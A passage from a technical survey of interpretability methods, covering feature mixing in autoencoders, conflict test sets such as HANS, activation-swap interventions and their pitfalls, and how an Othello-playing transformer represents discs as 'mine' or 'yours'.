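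The set of legal moves is computed from many squares of the board and loses some information about them. Shai and colleagues, by contrast, found that transformers preserved distinctions that made no difference to the next token. The two findings are compatible, because a variable may be decodable somewhere in a network without being the one a fine-tuned model relies on. In the XOR process, the last layer had lost some distinctions that all the layers together preserved. If the same happens in Othello, legal moves would be easier to use than the full board for a new task that reads from the last layer. Neither study tested this explanation.

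### Correlated latents that merge

Latents that vary together can end up mixed in a network's representation. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height. A network trained only on data from people whose foot length increases with their height may combine the two into a single variable for size.

A variational autoencoder may have to mix the true factors to fit its data best. The prior in these models usually treats their internal numbers, or codes, as independent. If one code stood for foot length and another for height, the model would assign too much probability to tall people with tiny feet, which lowers the likelihood of the real data. Träuble and colleagues prove that when the true factors are correlated and the codes are independent, a model can match the data distribution only if its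 codes mix the factors.

For example, suppose two factors c₁ and c₂ have equal variance. The covariance of c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂ is Var(c₁) − Var(c₂), which is zero however strongly c₁ and c₂ are correlated. If the factors are also jointly Gaussian, their sum and difference are independent, as the model requires.

The researchers found similar mixtures in pictures of simple 3D scenes in which larger objects tended to appear from particular viewing angles. One code followed the trend of size and angle changing together, and another followed deviations from that trend. The table gives their entanglement score, which measures how hard it is to assign two factors to separate codes. The spread around the trend is relative to the factors' range, and a smaller spread means a stronger correlation.

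| Spread around the trend | Size and angle | Median of the uncorrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| no correlation | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was much smaller in two other image data sets. Even with the strongest correlation, the correlated pairs scored 0.17 and 0.20, compared with 0.13 and 0.16 for the other pairs.

Mixing two factors in its codes did not prevent a model from handling new combinations of them. Of the 180 models trained with the strongest correlation, Träuble and colleagues chose the one that best separated the factors overall, although it still mixed size and angle. They gave it pictures whose combinations of size and angle had zero probability in training. The model reconstructed these pictures, and their codes extended the grid formed by the codes of the training pictures. The mixing could also be largely reversed.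 With 100 labelled pictures, a linear map from the two mixed codes to the two factors reduced the models' average entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, although 10,000 labels only reduced it to 0.15.

In these models, the mixture is in the network itself, because the codes are its own internal variables. In other cases, the researcher's measuring tool may produce the mixture. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show this in *Feature Hedging* for sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as sums of directions. They built synthetic activations from two perpendicular directions, f₁ and f₂, and trained an autoencoder with room for only one direction.

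When f₁ and f₂ occurred independently, the autoencoder's direction matched f₁, the more frequent of the two. In another experiment, f₁ occurred in 25% of inputs, and f₂ occurred in a fifth of those and nowhere else. The autoencoder then learned a mixture of the two directions, with a component along f₂ about a quarter as large as the one along f₁.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let the autoencoder have the direction d = f₁ cos θ + f₂ sin θ and reconstruct an activation vector a as (d·a)d. The vector is f₁ in 20% of inputs, f₁ + f₂ in 5%, and zero in the rest, so the average squared error is

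0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ).

The error is 0.050 at θ = 0, where d is exactly f₁, and falls to a minimum of about 0.038 at about 13 degrees, where d's component along f₂ is 0.24 times its component along f₁. A blended direction therefore reconstructs the data better than a pure one, although f₁ and f₂ are separate in the data. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "hedging". When f₂ was less likely to occur with f₁ than without it, the autoencoder mixed in a negative amount of f₂. When the features were only correlated or anticorrelated, an autoencoder with room for both directions recovered them separately.

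Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. They added 64 directions to a trained autoencoder, continued training it alongside an unchanged copy, and measured how much more the old directions had shifted along the new ones than along random directions. In Google's small model Gemma-2-2b, this measure fell steeply as they increased the original number of directions from 128 to 65,536, but it never reached zero. In one case, they added a single direction, which learned to respond to stylesheet code in web pages. The old direction that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages often use when linking to stylesheets.

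This is weaker evidence than the experiment with known features, because learned directions may overlap with one another more than with random ones for reasons other than hedging. A wider autoencoder only partly remedies hedging, since it may introduce a different fault called absorption. When one feature occurs only alongside a more general one, a wide autoencoder may stop using the general direction whenever the specific one is active.

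A narrow autoencoder may blend two variables that the network handles separately. Changing the blended direction then changes both variables, which could make them look like one. A linear probe trained on labelled examples can help to check for this. If the probe predicts each variable accurately in examples where the two differ, the activations contain both separately, and the blend may come from the autoencoder. But if the two variables rarely differ in the labelled examples, the probe can rely on one as a proxy for the other.

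## Test inputs that make candidate variables disagree

When two variables rarely disagree, inputs on which they do disagree can show which one a network follows. Researchers can find such inputs in existing data, write new ones, or make the variables disagree inside the network by moving activations from one input to another.

### Designing a conflict test

A test designer first lists the candidate variables and counts how often they agree. If disc colour and background agree on 95% of 10,000 pictures, only the other 500 can show whether a network follows the background. A network that does so scores 95% on colour overall, the same as a network that follows colour but makes random mistakes on 5% of the pictures.

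On a test set of only conflict pictures, a perfect colour tracker scores 1 and a perfect background tracker scores 0. A score p measured on n independent pictures has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = ½, where it is about 0.07 for 50 pictures. Fifty pictures are therefore enough to tell a score of 0 from a score of 1, but too few to distinguish a network that follows colour half the time from one that follows it 60% of the time. Finding 50 conflict pictures by random sampling would mean drawing about 1,000 pictures.

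A factorial design adds back the pictures where the two variables agree, so the test set contains every combination of their values. The table shows why this helps, using the three disc networks from earlier and a broken one that always answers "white".

| Disc | Background | A: follows disc | B: follows background | C: averages both | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | dark | black | black | black | white |
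| black | pale | black | white | white | white |
| white | dark | white | black | white | white |
| white | pale | white | white | white | white |

Network C and the broken network give the same outputs on the two conflict rows, and both score 50% there. Their outputs differ on the top row, because C outputs "black" when the disc and background are both dark.

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one candidate variable and are otherwise as alike as possible. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, with invented patient histories and five possible diagnoses. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on histories, some of which included an early suggestion of a diagnosis that was right 70% of the time. They then tested the model on each test history with and without a wrong suggestion.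 It scored 65.8% without the suggestion and 37.0% with it. Since the clinical evidence was the same, the suggestion must have caused the drop. But a model that followed only the suggestion would have scored zero, so this model used both the suggestion and the clinical evidence.

Naturally occurring exceptions are the least artificial conflict inputs, but they are rare and may share some other property that a network can exploit.

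### Word overlap against entailment

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". Every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so a network could get this right by checking for word overlap. The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" has the same words but doesn't entail the hypothesis.

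McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often word overlap and entailment disagree in MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs. Among pairs where every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, the premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 and did not in 261. Those 261 are weak evidence against using overlap as a shortcut, because 133 of them had a negation only in the premise, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A network could handle these with a second shortcut about negation and keep the first.

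They then built a test set called HANS around three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before it:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made from its words.
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

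For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a network couldn't use plausibility to find the answer. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) notes that a model which always follows the shortcuts should score 100% when the correct answer is "entailment" and 0% when it isn't.

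Four networks trained on MNLI came close to that pattern. The best of them, BERT, scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail, guessing would give 50%, but BERT's accuracy, averaged over templates, was about 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents.

These averages are less precise than you would expect from the number of examples. On the five constituent templates, BERT scored 50%, 0%, 22%, 1% and 8%. Treating the 5,000 examples as independent gives a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, but the spread between templates gives about 9 points. BERT's score on a different set of templates could therefore have been quite different, though probably still below chance.

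HANS is also only half of a factorial design, because every hypothesis in it overlaps fully with its premise. A network that answered "entailment" to any short, formulaic sentence would get the same scores as one that relied on overlap. Accuracy on MNLI rules out a network that always answers "entailment", but not one that does so only for short, formulaic sentences, because MNLI's sentences are of a different kind. Adding templates with little overlap would have distinguished the two explanations.

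BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed for HANS but had not learned to use it. McCoy and colleagues cite tests in which the same pretrained model handled subject-verb agreement well, yet it scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. It also improved on another team's sentences about comparisons, a construction absent from HANS, so it had learned more than the templates. But it also learned a new shortcut from the added examples. If they included passive sentences only where the answer was "non-entailment", BERT scored 0% on passives where the answer was "entailment".

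### Newer models on HANS

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested later language models without training them on the task. The table shows some of their results beside the original BERT's averages. Each cell lists accuracy on lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent examples.

| Model | Correct answer is "entailment" | Correct answer is "non-entailment" |
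|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MNLI | 95%, 99%, 100% | 16%, 4%, 16% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 99%, 100%, 96% | 42%, 6%, 1% |
| Mistral 7B | 54%, 58%, 49% | 96%, 74%, 76% |
| Gemini Pro | 81%, 89%, 78% | 98%, 49%, 47% |
| GPT-4 | 97%, 96%, 97% | 100%, 74%, 80% |

GPT-4 did well in both columns, though it was somewhat weak on subsequences. Mistral scored high in the right column, but it also rejected about half of the true entailments, so those scores don't show that it understood the sentences.

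Examples in the prompt can raise or lower accuracy. Three ordinary MNLI examples lowered Llama 2 Chat 70B's accuracy on the non-entailment sets from between 35% and 54% to below 4%. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that examples greatly improved the overall accuracy of Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without chat training.

Fine-tuning on MNLI still produces the old pattern in newer models. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both scored at least 92% on MNLI and 99% on HANS entailments, but only 39.2% and 45.1% on HANS non-entailments. The original BERT averaged about 12% on non-entailments, so the additional pretraining may have helped, though the training data also differed. *UNMASK* (2026) retrained BERT with three random seeds and found averages of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three non-entailment sets. For lexical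 overlap, the standard deviation between seeds was as large as the average.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Conflict inputs can also correct a researcher's description of a single feature. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran an unmodified BERT on 624,712 sentences from four data sets. For a given neuron in the last layer, they looked at the ten sentences from each data set that activated it most strongly.

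The sentences that most activated neuron 221 on the question site Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these data sets would have had good reason to label the neuron confidently, but the label would have failed on the other two.

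Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two annotators both saw a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of randomly chosen directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four data sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The data sets occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region for each data set. BERT also places similar sentences near each other, so those extreme sentences tend to share a topic whatever the direction represents. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there, and one annotator reported more patterns than the number of directions examined.

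Some directions were consistently related to particular words. For each pair of a neuron and a common word, the researchers sorted sentences into five groups by the neuron's activation and checked whether the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. Within a single data set, 23% to 30% of pairs showed this pattern, against 1.7% expected by chance, but only 1.9% showed it in all four data sets. The researchers use the term "dataset-level concept" for a direction that is meaningful only within one data set's region.

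Neuron 221 could still have a consistent role despite the study's results. The ten sentences that activate it most strongly are a poor sample of its activity, and a neuron that mixes several variables could respond most strongly to unrelated topics. This is a reason to check a label on several kinds of text, and researchers sometimes fit truth probes on several contexts at once for the same reason.

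### Swapping activations between inputs

An interchange intervention, a form of activation patching, creates a conflict inside the network. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, then runs the network on a base input and a source input. They copy the activations thought to carry one of the algorithm's variables from the source run into the base run and compare the output with the algorithm's prediction.

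Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and w. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 6, 8. If we copy some activations from the source run into the base run, the network's answer depends on what those activations represent.

| Copied activations carry | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| nothing the network uses | 6 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| y | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
| w | 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 |
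| x + y | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| y + w | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| x + y + w | 18 |

Each candidate predicts a different answer, so one well-chosen pair can distinguish all seven. Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs and report how often the output matches the prediction.

A variable may be spread over many neurons, in which case copying whole neurons would also move other variables. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activations as new coordinates. They swap one coordinate and map the result back. If the coordinate is the position along a direction d of length 1, the new activations are

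h′ = h_base + (d·h_source − d·h_base)d.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns which directions to swap by training them so that the swap produces the predicted outputs.

### Objections to activation swaps

A learned map can produce the predicted outputs even if the network doesn't follow the algorithm. Suppose that one layer stores x, y and w, and the next layer adds all three in one step. A linear map can rewrite (x, y, w) as (x + y, w, y). Replacing the first coordinate with its value from the other input and mapping back gives (8, 2, 3), so the network outputs 13, as if it had first computed x + y. With a different linear map, to (y + w, x, y), the same procedure makes the network output 15, as if it had first computed y + w. Both maps produce the predicted output for every pair of inputs, although the network computes neither sum.

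Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove far more generally that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map can be any function. Roughly, when a layer's activations still differ between inputs, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and produce activations that lead to the right output. This resembles the over-powerful probe that computes the Othello board from the list of moves.

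The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which can't do this much computation. But Sutter and colleagues point out that this choice assumes networks encode information linearly, and that without this assumption there is no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network would be a useful check. If it does equally well there, its success comes from the map rather than from what the network learned. The example with three numbers shows that linear maps also leave some ambiguity, so a successful swap is better evidence that a layer contains the variable in a usable form than that the network computed it there.

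Makelov and colleagues raised a different problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Swapping activations along a direction can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose a network that labels discs as black or white has three activations. The first, a, is 2 for black discs and 0 for white ones, but it doesn't affect the output. The second, b, is always 0. The third, c, is 1 for black and 0 for white. The network outputs "black" when b + c exceeds ½, so on ordinary pictures only c determines the output.

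A researcher now swaps along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between a and b, from a black-disc picture into a white-disc picture. The activations change from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), and since b + c is now 1, the answer becomes "black". The direction combines a, which varies with colour but doesn't affect the answer, with b, which affects the answer but is the same in every picture, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude that it is the network's colour feature. The paper doesn't reject swapping along directions altogether, but its result means that a change in output is not enough to validate a direction.

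Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the formal definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues observed to the way those researchers trained and evaluated their directions. In the small example, recording b on ordinary pictures would easily settle the disagreement by showing that b never changes. In a large network, later layers may ignore part of a direction while the rest still carries the variable, so an ignored part isn't sufficient reason to reject the direction.

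### Inputs unlike anything in training

Conflict inputs are often strange, and a network's response to them may differ from anything it does on ordinary data. Suppose a disc network computes

f = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

where x₁ is 1 for a black disc, x₂ is 1 for a dark background, and the answer is "black" when f exceeds ½. On the training pictures x₁ and x₂ are equal, so the ReLU term is zero and the answer comes entirely from the disc. For a white disc on a dark background, the term becomes 1 and the network answers "black". A researcher might conclude that the network had been following the background all along, when the conflict picture had activated a unit that was silent throughout training.

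The network's outputs aren't enough to resolve this, because x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives the same answer on all four combinations while relying on the background in training. Resolving it would require checking whether the units that produce the answer on conflict inputs are also active on ordinary ones.

Testing a network on inputs that make the candidate variables disagree shows directly how it behaves on inputs of that kind. It is harder to infer from its response to these unusual inputs what a feature represented on familiar ones.

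Controls can show how much of an effect is due to the input being unusual. Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "and false is not true" to the end of hypotheses, which introduces a negation without changing their meaning. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. It fell only to 67.4% when they instead added repeated phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red". More than half of the first drop may therefore be unrelated to negation, although the two additions also differed in length and position.

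Human readers provide a partial control for the difficulty of HANS. Paid online annotators averaged 76%, well below the 92% that another study reported for MNLI, so the sentences are hard. But the annotators did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), and linguists averaged 97%. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't make human readers favour "entailment", though it might still make a network do so. The same concern applies to image classifiers tested on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture.

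The opposite mistake is to reject a label because it fails on inputs very different from those it was based on. One of BERT's dataset-level directions could track a concept reliably in Wikipedia text and mean nothing in novels. The label would then be correct for Wikipedia, and the error would be applying it more widely.

### When the training data contain no conflicts

Sometimes the intended variable and its proxy coincide throughout the training data. Gao and colleagues created such a case by having a model predict the last number in triples of the form (y − 2, y + 2, y) from the other two. Two rules fit every example: "add 2 to the first" and "subtract 2 from the second". After ordinary fine-tuning on 200 examples, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule on 65.3% of inputs where the rules give different answers, and the second on 34.7%.

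They resolved the tie by stating the intended rule in words during training. Their method minimises

L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋),

where L₀ is the ordinary loss, L₊ is the loss when the prompt also says which number to use, and L₋ is the loss when it names the wrong one. The minus sign penalises the model for giving the training answer under the wrong instruction. Without any instruction at test time, the model then followed the intended number on 96% to 100% of conflict inputs. Merely putting the right instruction in the training prompts gave between 37% and 56%. The method works only if somebody already knows which variable is the proxy and can describe it.

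In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) intervene after training instead. Suppose a classifier is trained to guess people's professions from biographies in which every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders to find the features that influence the classifier's answer. A person then inspects each feature and sets to zero those they judge irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example of features the person might remove.

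SHIFT does not require biographies of male nurses, but it does require evidence that a feature tracks gender rather than nursing. That evidence can come from other text, where one appears without the other. The person judging the feature can therefore fall for the BERT illusion if they look at too narrow a sample. If an autoencoder direction mixes gender and nursing, removing it would also remove part of the intended variable.

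SHIFT is interesting because it selects features without conflict data, but later tests often relax that condition. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the human judge with a procedure that chose features by their effect on gender predictions in a balanced set, where gender no longer predicts profession. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model as the judge and improved biased classifiers built on two small language models. But it also preselected features using information about the spurious variable, and scores with and without the judge's filter were highly correlated (r = 0.81). These results are better evidence that removing features works than that anyone can pick the right features without conflict data.

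*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that trains several classifiers to fit the same training labels but give different answers on unlabelled data from the setting where the classifier will be used. A person then labels a few of those inputs, and the method keeps the classifier whose answers match those labels. For the disc pictures, one classifier might use colour and another the background. They would disagree on an unlabelled picture of a black disc on a pale background, and one correct label would be enough to choose between them.

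This requires the new data to include inputs on which the variables conflict, though nobody has to know beforehand which variables those will be. If colour and background still agreed in the new data, the classifiers could give different answers only by disagreeing about something else, and the labels would not help to choose between colour and background.

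## Board-game models that code squares by whose turn it is

A network that predicts both players' moves in a game might represent a disc as "black" or as "mine", meaning that it belongs to the player to move. The two labels agree when black is to move and disagree when white is, so they conflict in about half the positions of an ordinary game. The first researchers to probe an Othello network didn't compare the two, because they trained their probes only on black and white.

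### A network trained on lists of moves

Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of an eight-by-eight board. Black moves first. On each move, a player places a disc on an empty square and must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of their own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move. Because a move can flip discs several squares away, a disc often no longer belongs to the player who placed it.

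In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Its input has one token per move, such as "E3", and nothing about the board, the rules, the colours or whose turn it is. They trained it on 20 million games generated by choosing legal moves at random, and trained a second network on games from human championships.

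The first network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network and 5.17% for the championship network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on games that did not open with C4, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, only modestly better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. The best nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer, was wrong on 1.7%. Nonlinear probes on the random network were wrong on at least 25%, so the low error rate depended on something the trained network had learned.

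To test whether the network used this information, they changed its activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified one square differently. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that board.

These results seemed to show that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. According to Nanda, researchers disagreed about this before anyone knew the answer. Chris Olah predicted that the probe was doing further computation on linear features, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, thought the representation was nonlinear.

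### A neuron that reversed its meaning every move

Nanda noticed neurons that were active on every other move, on odd moves in some games and on even moves in others. One of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, seemed to respond when square D1 was white and E2 was black on odd moves, and when those colours were swapped on even moves.

This rule makes more sense in terms of whose turn it is than in terms of colour. Black usually moves on odd turns and white on even ones, so in both cases D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc of the player to move. Nanda later found a third condition, that C0 is empty (he numbers the columns from zero). The three squares lie on a diagonal, so a disc played on C0 would trap the one on D1. The neuron therefore detects one way in which C0 can be a legal move.

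Othello's rules are the same for both players, so if every disc changed colour, black's legal moves would become white's. With a relative code, one neuron can detect the diagonal pattern for both players, while a black-and-white code would need a separate neuron for each player or a neuron that also took the turn into account.

To test this idea, Nanda trained a linear probe to tell black pieces from white on only the odd moves or only the even ones. The probe was nearly perfect on those moves, and it worked reasonably well on the others once he reversed its answers.

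### Why a linear probe misses the colours

For a square that holds a disc, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let s be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The relative code is then m = cs, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Since c² = 1, the covariance between colour and code is

Cov(c, m) = E[c·cs] − E[c]E[m] = E[s] − E[c]E[m].

If the square holds black and white discs equally often, E[c] is zero and the covariance equals E[s]. E[s] is zero when each player is to move in half the positions, and a least-squares probe would then give m a weight of zero.

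A linear probe's ability to read the colour from m therefore depends on how often each player is to move in the data. A probe that answers "black" for every "mine" is right whenever black is to move (s = +1), so its accuracy on discs is (1 + E[s])/2.

| Positions with black to move | Average of s | Accuracy of reading "mine" as "black" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
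| 0% | −1 | 0% |

The first and last rows correspond to the probe that Nanda trained on one player's moves and tested on the other's. The third row corresponds to a linear probe trained on whole games. Having s in the activations as well doesn't help this probe, because c = ms is an XOR of m and s.

If the nonlinear probe computed this XOR, as Nanda suspects, that would also explain why Li and colleagues could use it to edit the board. The derivative of c = ms with respect to m is s, so a gradient step towards "black" raises m when black is to move and lowers it when white is. They would have been pushing the activations along the relative direction, with the correct sign each time, without knowing that this direction existed.

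### Reading and editing "mine"

Nanda and colleagues tested the relative code systematically on the same network. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", trained a linear probe for each layer, and tested the probes on 1,000 new games. The best probe was right on 99.6% of squares. A linear probe for black, white and empty never exceeded 75.0%, while a nonlinear probe for the same labels reached 98.7%.

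They edited a board by adding the probe's direction for the new label to the activations at every layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included.

| Edit | Errors with no intervention | Gradient descent on the nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
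| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A single position can't show whether such a direction stands for "mine" or "black", because when black is to move, turning a disc into "mine" and turning it black are the same change. Stronger evidence comes from 1,000 test positions, in which one direction per square worked without any adjustment for whose turn it was. If the network had stored colours, the same intervention would have had the wrong effect whenever the other player was to move.

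The intervention worked well only if it covered enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or that the network may partly undo the edit. Someone who edited only one layer could therefore have wrongly concluded that the direction had little effect.

Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens, are also consistent with the relative code. At each move, some attended only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's.

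Whether a representation is linear depends on which variable it is taken to represent. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. This could be a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. Similarly, the Othello activations are linear in "mine" but not in "black".

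### What the 75% consisted of

Garg tested whether an accuracy of 75% for black, white and empty shows that the activations contain a weak linear code for colour. The test measured how accurately squares could be classified from simple inputs, without working out any flips. For each square, these inputs included whether anyone had played there, which player had, and how many moves ago. Together they describe the board as it would look if discs never changed colour.

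As in the meta-analysis experiment, the score U measures how much of the remaining accuracy the network's activations provide. The ceiling is exactly 1 here because the list of moves determines the board. The table shows the results when every predictor is linear.

| Labels | Accuracy from disc placement | Accuracy from activations | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | 0.762 | 0.745 | −0.07 |
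| mine, yours, empty | 0.803 | 0.986 | 0.93 |

The linear probe for colours did slightly worse than prediction from the simple inputs. When a more flexible model predicted the board from disc placement, the two values of U were −0.30 and 0.92, which leads to the same conclusion. Garg also trained linear probes on the simple inputs and the activations together. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.001 for the colour labels and raised it by 0.180 for the relative labels.

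Most of the 75% accuracy seems to come from recognising empty squares, which made up about 46% of the cases. A probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of every disc would score 0.46 + 0.54/2, or 0.73. If the actual probe got every empty square right, its score of 0.745 means it got the colour right for only about 53% of discs, close to the 50% expected from the covariance argument.

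Nonlinear probes for colour also seem to need more training data than linear probes for "mine". With only about 4,700 training positions per square, Garg's nonlinear colour probe scored 0.89, recovering 45% of the headroom above the more flexible floor, while the linear probe for the relative labels scored 0.986. One would expect this difference if the activations contain "mine" directly and the colour probe also has to learn to combine it with the turn.

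### How the network works out who owns each disc

Finding the empty squares is easy, because a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads. Ownership is harder to track because later moves can flip a piece to the other player.

They also found a direction for "flipped", meaning that the latest move had changed a disc's colour. A linear probe for it reached 97% on F1, which combines precision and recall. To test whether the network used this direction, they subtracted it for a disc that had just flipped. The average number of errors, measured against the board without that flip, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore uses the direction, although the edit was less effective than adding "mine" or "yours".

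A disc's relative label is m = cs, where the sign of c gives its colour and the sign of s gives the player to move. After an ordinary move, s changes sign, so a disc that stays the same colour changes from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. If a disc flips, c changes sign too, so m stays the same. A feature for flipped discs could help the network find these exceptions, but nobody has shown that this is its role. The network doesn't update one stored board move by move, because it would need a layer for each of up to 60 moves.

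#### Local rules

Individual neurons seem to apply local rules to the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an online report by Lin and others, describes one such neuron in layer 1. If a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent of the player to move.

The neuron's output is correct if the disc on A4 trapped those on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the move to A4 may have been legal because it trapped discs along a different line, in which case B4 and C4 might not have flipped. The neuron's conditions are therefore a proxy for the flip, and the network would need other neurons to correct the resulting errors.

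In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how many neurons such rules describe. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variance.

They then switched off the neurons that the trees linked to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a square legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, this reduced the square's probability to below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern. In control positions, where a different pattern made the same square legal, the drop was that large in 8%. The rules identify neurons that matter for particular patterns, but the smaller drops in most positions suggest that other mechanisms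 also contribute.

Singh and colleagues labelled the squares in the trees' inputs only as "mine", "yours" or "empty". These labels worked well for many neurons, but the researchers didn't compare them with "black" and "white".

Local rules that work on typical games may fail on unusual ones. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites evidence from Vafa and others that the championship network sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games did not have this problem. Human players choose only a small part of the legal moves, so training on their games puts less pressure on a network to learn rules that hold everywhere.

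#### Structure shared between squares

Separate linear probes use three directions for each of the 64 squares, or 192 in total. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these directions have a common structure. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each of the three relative labels. It converts the activations into a matrix B and scores each label on each square as

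rᵀBf.

With 52 numbers for each square and two for each label, this probe was about 99% accurate and had 58% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes to a similar size with a standard method, accuracy fell to 85%.

One of the two dimensions for the labels separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated "mine" from "yours". The same distinction between "mine" and "yours" thus works for squares across the board, so the network doesn't seem to use an unrelated code for each one. The square vectors also reflected the board's layout. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's own belonged to its neighbours on the board, far more than in two control probes.

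Editing the board through this structure produced almost no errors, even when the edit changed several squares at once. But the researchers tried many edit strengths for each position, so a single fixed strength might work less well. They don't claim that the network itself uses this factorisation. Their experiment can't compare relative and absolute codes, because they trained the probe on relative labels from the start.

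#### Legal moves before the board

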